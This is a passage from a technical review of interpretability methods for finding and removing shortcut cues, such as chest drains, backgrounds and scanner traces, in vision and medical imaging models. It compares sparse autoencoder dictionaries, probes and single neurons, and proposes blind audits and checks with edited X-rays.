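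However, a clinical note is often real evidence. A radiologist reads an X-ray differently after learning that the patient has a fever or has just had surgery. Heads that let a misleading sentence override the image may also let an accurate note clarify an ambiguous image, so a medical test of this edit should include helpful notes as well as misleading ones.

Editing the encoder could even make a model rely more on the text of the question and the notes, because removing a drain feature may also remove some visual evidence about the lungs.

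### The experiment that is still missing

A targeted search found no study that removes a named clinical cue inside the vision encoder and then measures the effect on the generated report. Four studies come close, but each lacks at least one of these elements.

| Study | Named clinical cue | Edit to the encoder's output | Effect on generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues | No, everyday objects | Yes | Yes, but removal only in two examples |
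| Abdulaal and colleagues | Yes, a pacemaker | Yes | No, only on regenerated images |
| Bouzid and colleagues | Yes, several findings and devices | No, in the language model | Yes |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | No, features chosen by error counts | No, in the language model | Yes |

A researcher could run such an experiment with existing components by subtracting drain features from all of RAD-DINO's patch activations, passing the result to MAIRA-2 and counting how often its reports mention a pneumothorax for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. A successful edit would reduce false reports of pneumothorax in patients with only a drain, without causing more missed cases in patients with only a pneumothorax. Subtracting matched random features would again serve as the control.

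The test should first give the model only the image. MAIRA-2 can also take the reason for the examination and the report on an earlier X-ray as input, and either may mention a drain or a collapsed lung. That text could supply the cue even after the edit has removed it from the image.

Even a perfect edit would leave a problem, because the report should still mention the drain. One solution would be to run the generator twice, taking the description of devices from the original activations and the pneumothorax statement from the edited ones. The two runs could contradict each other, for example if the second described the lungs as if the patient had never received a drain, so a radiologist would have to check the combined report as a whole.

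## Where the cases agree and where they differ

In every case below, researchers found a model component that responds to the cue, but they measured the effect of removing it in only some cases. Where a study had no worst group in the strict sense, the fifth column gives the closest equivalent, such as accuracy on pictures with a misleading word.

| Cue | Place in the image | Named in advance | Component found | Worst group after removal | Cost |
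|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Local | Yes | Dictionary features | Better | None; overall accuracy rose |
| Land or water background | Spread over the scene | Yes, except with DIAL+ | Dictionary features, probably not all of them | Better, by 1 to 37 points | Up to about 1 point of average accuracy |
| Written words on objects | Local | Yes | 495 dictionary features | Better | 0.7 points on ordinary pictures |
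| Text in X-ray corners | Local | Yes | An attention head | No accuracy test; few diagnoses changed | No test |
| Chest drains | Local, in varying positions | In one of two prompts | 24 or 38 dictionary features | Better after a training penalty; nobody switched the features off | Unclear with 25 test patients per group |
| Rulers, plasters, red skin | Local | Yes | Neurons | Sensitivity to the cue barely fell | None on clean images |
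| Tissue folds | Local | Yes | Five dictionary features | More tumours with folds detected | Unclear, because sensitivity ignores false alarms |
| Hospital and scanner traces | No fixed place | Yes, from records | Dictionary features that correlate with the scanner | No test | No test |
| Patient's sex | No fixed place | Yes | Dictionary features in brain scans | No test | No test |
| Pacemaker, in a report generator | Local | Yes | A dictionary feature | No test on reports | No test |

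Removal worked best for blond hair and written words. Both cues occupy a small part of the picture, but size alone doesn't explain the result, because rulers and plasters are just as small and switching off their neurons achieved little. How the components were chosen may matter more. Joseph and colleagues compared images with and without the cue, while the melanoma audit labelled each neuron by the images that activate it most. The audit also used neurons instead of dictionary features, so the cases don't show which difference was decisive.

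For cues that have no fixed location in the image, researchers have found features that correlate with the scanner or the patient's sex, but they did not switch those features off and test the model on the worst-performing group. In almost every case, someone had identified the cue before the search began, so the results are mostly about repairing known shortcuts rather than discovering new ones.

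### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss the shortcut. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained dictionaries of 2,000 features on DINOv2, and a top-K SAE explained 89.5% of the variance. The remaining 10.5% could contain a shortcut, because a signal that accounts for little of the variance can still strongly affect the classifier.

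Suppose the first number in an activation reflects the shape of the chest and has a variance of 99, while the second reflects the scanner and has a variance of 1. A dictionary that captures only the first number explains 99% of the variance. For a linear classifier, leaving out constants, the score splits into two parts:

*s* = *w* · *ẑ* + *w* · *e*

If the classifier's score depends only on the second number, all the variation in the score comes from *w* · *e*, the part that the dictionary leaves out. If a probe fitted to the reconstruction error *e* detects the cue, switching off features will leave some of the cue behind. Comparing *w* · *e* between images with and without the cue then shows whether the classifier uses what remains.

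A top-K SAE can also miss a cue that has its own feature. If *k* other features have higher scores, the SAE sets that feature to zero even though its score is positive. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. The dictionary in the drain experiment kept 64 features per patch. In a patch full of ribs and wires, a faint drain's feature might not be among those 64, and switching it off would then change nothing in that patch.

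### One cue, several features

Zhang and colleagues also work out when a single feature can represent a concept. They define a concept as the set of inputs that belong to it. A ReLU feature can separate this set from all other inputs only if a flat boundary can divide the two. The exact condition is

Conv(*C*) ∩ closure of Conv(*D*) = ∅

where *C* contains the activations with the concept and *D* the rest. Conv is the convex hull, the region that results from filling in all the space between a set's points.

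Backgrounds can easily violate this condition. Suppose a single number describes the scenery, with forests at −2, lakes at 0 and deserts at 2. A feature's score before the ReLU is *wx* + *b*, so its score for a lake is the average of its scores for a forest and a desert. Any feature that is active on both forests and deserts is therefore active on lakes too. Combining several such features does not help, since all of them are active on lakes. The dictionary needs one feature for forests and another for deserts, and removing only one leaves the other half of the land cue in place. This splitting would explain why projection worked better than zeroing in Yalavarthi and colleagues' test on Waterbirds. However, the theorems describe which features can exist, and training may not find them.

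A specific feature can also absorb a general one. Suppose a chest drain and an ECG wire have unit-length directions at right angles, and an X-ray contains one unit of each. Two separate features would have a total strength of 2, but a single combined feature would have a strength of only √2 ≈ 1.41. The combined feature has a lower L1 penalty, and in a top-K SAE it uses one of the *k* places instead of two. The dictionary may therefore use the combined feature for patients who have both devices and leave the drain feature at zero. The drain feature would look correct on the images that activate it most, but switching it off would do nothing for those patients.

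A feature in a language model can be narrower than its label. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. A vision feature labelled "chest drain" could similarly respond only to the type of drain that was common in its training images.

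Cues that resemble the disease cause a different problem, because an ordinary SAE computes all its feature strengths in one step, which works best when the feature directions are almost at right angles. In tests on handwritten digits, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary SAEs tend to learn dictionaries of such directions, which limits how well they extract correlated features. Their alternative uses matching pursuit, which selects the best-fitting feature, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what is left. Its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of ordinary SAEs levelled off.

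Matching pursuit does not guarantee a clean removal, though. In the earlier example with 1 unit of disease along (1, 0) and 2 units of drain along (0.6, 0.8), the activation is (2.2, 1.6). Matching pursuit first selects the drain at strength 2.6, which leaves (0.64, −0.48), and then the disease at 0.64. Switching off this drain feature has the same effect as projecting out the drain direction, so it also removes part of the disease signal.

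### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Training a second dictionary on the same activations often produces different features. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained each dictionary four times, changing only the random seed. To compare two runs, they paired the features one to one and looked for the pairing *π* with the highest average similarity:

stability = max over *π* of the mean of cos(*d<sub>j</sub>*, *d′*<sub>*π*(*j*)</sub>)

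On DINOv2, the average similarity between matched features from two runs was 0.54 for top-K SAEs and 0.71 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. An average around 0.5 could mean that half the concepts return in the second run and the other half are new, which is how Fel and colleagues interpret it as a first approximation. It could also mean that every feature has a partner with a similarity of about 0.5. Someone looking for a shortcut needs to know whether the features for that particular cue return, which an average over the whole dictionary doesn't show.

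The researchers proposed archetypal SAEs as a remedy. These keep each feature close to a weighted average of real activations, and in its relaxed form the method raised stability to 0.93. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the improvement to the starting point. Two archetypal runs begin with identical dictionaries, so they agree perfectly before training starts. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits:

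| Dictionary | Distance between two runs (0 = identical) | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-K, random starts | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary top-K, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

An ordinary SAE with a shared start was thus more stable than the archetypal one. In a test on a small language model, archetypal dictionaries also had random starts. The distance between two runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while ordinary dictionaries ended at 0.17. These results cover only one class of images and one layer of a language model, which is too little to judge the method in general. Still, agreement between two runs is evidence of a real feature only if the runs could have disagreed. Two dictionaries with the same start can also both lack the same cue.

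For shortcut removal, researchers could train several dictionaries from independent initializations, select features from each by the same rule, and compare how removing those features affects the worst group. Removal may have the same effect in every run even if the features differ.

Another option is to pool many runs. In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained 100 transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a second set of activations instead of rebuilding their input. They kept about 5,000 of 1.5 million candidate chest X-ray patterns, including 400 for devices and 500 for artefacts. They have not tested the effect of removing these patterns. Their selection also favoured clinically relevant patterns, which could discard shortcut features. And because the transcoders received the radiologist's report along with the image, a "device" pattern may respond to the word "tube"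 and not to a tube on the X-ray.

### Features that depend on the whole image

People usually interpret a feature by looking at the patches and images that activate it most, which works poorly if the feature has no stable location. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured how firmly CLIP's features are tied to a place. They cut two crops from the same picture, shifted by one patch, and compared where each feature was active in the area that both crops share. Their contextual dependency score uses the earth mover's distance (EMD), the average distance that the activation in one map would have to travel to match the other:

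score of *j* = mean over 5 images of [EMD(map 1, map 2) ÷ diagonal of the shared area]

For example, suppose a feature is active on a single patch, and in the second crop that activity appears three patches to the right and four down, a distance of 5 patches. In a model with a 14-by-14 grid, the shared area is 13 by 13 patches with a diagonal of 18.4, so the score is 5/18.4, or 0.27. Ro and colleagues counted scores above 0.14 as high for this model.

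Between 15% and 32% of the features in three CLIP models had high scores. These features were active mainly on outlier tokens, a few patches with unusually large activations. Earlier research had found these patches mostly in plain background areas and linked them to information about the whole image. The high-scoring features that Ro and colleagues illustrate have diffuse activations, and the images that activate them most have less in common. A person inspecting such a feature might see bright spots on empty walls in unrelated pictures and dismiss the feature as noise.

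Removing all the high-scoring features raised the ImageNet accuracy of newly fitted linear classifiers by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Removing the low-scoring features instead lowered accuracy by 10.0 and 2.5 points in two models but raised it by 2.2 points in the third. Ro and colleagues did not test whether any of these features carried a shortcut.

A scanner trace could fall into either group, because the score measures dependence on context, not the area a cue covers. If a scanner's noise activates a feature equally in every patch, the maps for both crops are uniform and the score is zero. A search for scanner effects should therefore include the low-scoring features and compare their average strength over whole images.

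### What ten features keep

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) measured how much information a handful of features preserves. They used 909,873 CT and MRI slices and two frozen encoders, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. On anatomy recognition tasks, ten features kept 87.8% of the AUC of BiomedParse's full embedding and 82.4% of DINOv3's.

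These percentages are flattering, because an AUC of 0.5 is chance. The full embeddings scored 0.907 and 0.912, so ten features scored about 0.80 and 0.75. Counting only the part above chance, BiomedParse kept

(0.796 − 0.5) ÷ (0.907 − 0.5) = 73%

and DINOv3 kept 61%. Dictionaries trained on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights reached an AUC of up to 0.651, which would count as 72% of the full embedding's AUC by the original calculation.

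Ten features are enough to tell an abdominal scan from a chest scan, but they could easily omit a cue that appears in few images or changes them only slightly. Wesp and colleagues could not test whether ten features would miss a diagnostic shortcut, because their dataset excludes disease. An audit should therefore search the whole dictionary. A small set of features may be more useful for repair, since a classifier with ten inputs can use a shortcut only through those ten. Someone would have to test each one against the suspected cues, because a feature named "rib" might also vary with the scanner.

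The copy with random weights also served as a control for features that only look meaningful. In some settings, SAEs reconstructed its activations almost as well as those of the trained encoder, explaining 59–92% of the variance compared with 89–94%. Wesp and colleagues also scored how consistently a dictionary's best features correspond to particular organs. The scores were 0.36–0.71 for DINOv3, 0.04–0.39 for BiomedParse and 0.04–0.20 for the random copy. Wesp and colleagues conclude that the random copy falls well below both trained encoders, but its range overlaps with that of BiomedParse, so some BiomedParse dictionaries were no more consistent than some from the random copy.

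Dictionaries trained on language models with random weights can also produce features that seem interpretable, possibly because a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. A feature for black borders in a random encoder may therefore respond to real black borders, and a classifier could still use it as a shortcut. Finding the feature there shows only that the encoder did not have to learn it.

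Wesp and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe the 100 most consistent features of each encoder. A second copy of the model then picked the right description out of five for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's. Some descriptions mentioned the type of scan, the imaging plane or patient demographics, which would help in a search for shortcuts. But the copy that wrote them had also received the scans' metadata, so it may have taken these terms from there.

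### Plain probes and single neurons

When labels for a cue exist, a probe is the simplest alternative to a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary classifiers, using a language model's activations on 113 text datasets. In their main test, they used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, once with SAE classifiers included and once without. Including them did not improve the average test AUC, even when training examples were scarce or the classes unbalanced. In direct comparisons, SAE classifiers also did not help with mislabelled training data, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data.

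The study also shows that a weak baseline can make a dictionary look good. SAE classifiers that combined information from the whole text won on 19.6% of datasets against baselines that used only the last token. This fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text.

A dictionary is therefore unlikely to be the best detector of an already labelled cue. The difference of means is the stronger alternative for removing the cue. When Fel and colleagues used it to erase a cue from a frozen encoder, it worked about as well as balanced training.

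Using single neurons takes even less work, because nobody has to train a dictionary. Arora and colleagues found that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which weakens the usual objection that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Zhang and colleagues also cite an argument by Cammarata (2026) that neurons which seem to mix concepts often detect a single coherent pattern.

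In their own framework, whether a neuron seems to mix concepts depends on which concepts people have words for. A neuron that responds to both tigers and cars may detect a single pattern with no common name.

Even when each neuron detects a single pattern, a shortcut may not be easy to remove, because many neurons can contribute to detecting a feature such as a ruler. This is one possible reason pruning failed in the melanoma classifier.

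It is also unclear whether the finding about language models applies to vision encoders, where dictionary features have so far done better than neurons. A direct comparison would use MLP neurons and dictionary features from the same vision encoder, with the same cue and selection rule.

### Cues that nobody has named

Defenders of dictionaries argue that testing them on known cues misses their main purpose. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish acting on a known concept from discovering an unknown one. A probe needs labels for the concept, so someone must choose it first. A dictionary supplies a list of candidate concepts, from which a researcher can pick those that predict an outcome of interest.

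Peng and colleagues also argue that a feature used for discovery does not have to be reliable. Once it has suggested a concept, a researcher can label that concept directly in the data and no longer needs the feature. A feature that responds to only some ECG wires could still prompt someone to label all of them and compute worst-group accuracy. In one study they review, SAE features produced more statistically significant hypotheses about text data than other methods, and raters found them more helpful. Peng and colleagues list spurious correlations in health care as an application, but their evidence comes mainly from text.

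Features helped Kantamneni and colleagues find flaws in two datasets. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a feature for full stops and other punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could learn to separate them by their endings rather than by the writing itself. In a grammar dataset, another feature led them to sentences that human annotators had wrongly labelled as grammatical.

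They then showed that logistic regression could have led to the same discoveries. In the first case, they ran the classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. This is good evidence that a dictionary wasn't necessary, but they ran the check after they had learned from the SAE feature what to look for. A classifier also provides only one direction, which may combine several cues, while a dictionary can list them separately.

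The clinical cases so far offer little support for the defenders. A radiologist discovered the chest-drain shortcut by reviewing a network's errors. Olesen and colleagues found the previously unreported ECG wires by clustering activations, and Pahde and colleagues found a bluish tint in skin images by grouping the contributions of neurons. Dictionary studies have mostly recovered cues that were already known. The automated search for drains came closest to a discovery, but even its more open prompt mentioned medical devices. DIAL+ was not given a name for the bird background, and it worked well in one of two encoders. Dictionaries are newer than the other methods, so they have had less time to produce discoveries.

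A fair test would hide the cue from the people or models that search for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on older methods in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models that demonstrably relied on artefacts planted in the training images. They then tested whether maps of important pixels, concept-based explanations or rankings of influential training images would reveal this reliance to a user who did not know about the artefact. These methods were ineffective for unknown artefacts, especially those that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. The pixel maps could also indicate that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

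None of the dictionary studies in the table used this design. To repeat it with dictionary features, one team could train some models with a planted cue and others without, and a second team could search them all without knowing which is which. The score would have to count false alarms as well as discoveries, because an auditor who reports a shortcut in every model would never miss one. To show what the dictionary adds, other auditors could spend the same amount of time working with heat maps, clusters of errors or single neurons. Some of the planted cues should be traces that people cannot see, since inspection is most likely to fail on those.

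### Checking an audit with edited images

Edited images can test a suspected shortcut without relying on anyone's interpretation of a feature. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray according to a text prompt. The system combines an existing X-ray generator with a method for modifying images, and needed no further training. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six findings kept for later tests, the requested change appeared in 89–99% of images.

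Cooke and colleagues took X-rays with no findings, added one finding at a time and measured how four existing models changed their predictions for the other findings. In Ark+, one of the four, adding a lung mass raised those predictions by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers conclude that the models use unrelated disease as a shortcut. When they trained a new model on real and edited images together, its AUC improved by 3–19% in internal tests and by 1–11% for five of six findings in external tests. The new model also learned a small reverse shortcut and tended to miss a second finding when one was already present, because each edited image had only one added finding.

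The edits limit these conclusions. An enlarged heart appeared in 35–50% of the images for most other prompts and in 92% of those for fluid in the lungs, so a higher prediction for an enlarged heart was often correct. Some findings also make others more likely for medical reasons. The readers saw no unedited images, and the editor may leave traces that people cannot see but a model can detect. Running an X-ray through the editor with a prompt that requests no change would show how much of the effect comes from the editing.

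With a suitable editor, the same approach could check a dictionary audit. For an X-ray *x* and a copy *x′* with an added drain, a researcher would measure the change in the selected features and the change in the pneumothorax score, *Δ* = *s*(*x′*) − *s*(*x*), and then measure *Δ* again with the features switched off. The share of the effect that passes through the features is

1 − *Δ*<sub>off</sub> ÷ *Δ*<sub>on</sub>

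If adding a drain raises the score by 0.8 normally and by 0.2 with the features off, the features account for 75% of the effect. The possible results point to different problems:

| Do the features respond to the edit? | Does the score change? | With the features off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Most of the change disappears | The features carry the shortcut |
| Yes | Yes | Most of the change remains | The cue also reaches the output through other features or the reconstruction error |
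| Yes | No | Still no change | The model encodes the cue but does not rely on it |
| No | Yes | The change remains | The researcher chose the wrong features, or the dictionary lacks the cue |

RoentMod adds diseases, so this test would need an editor that can draw a realistic drain without changing the lungs. Researchers don't need an image generator to test some traces that have no fixed place in the image. They can recompress a photograph, or scan the same glass slide on a second machine, and then make the same measurements on both versions.
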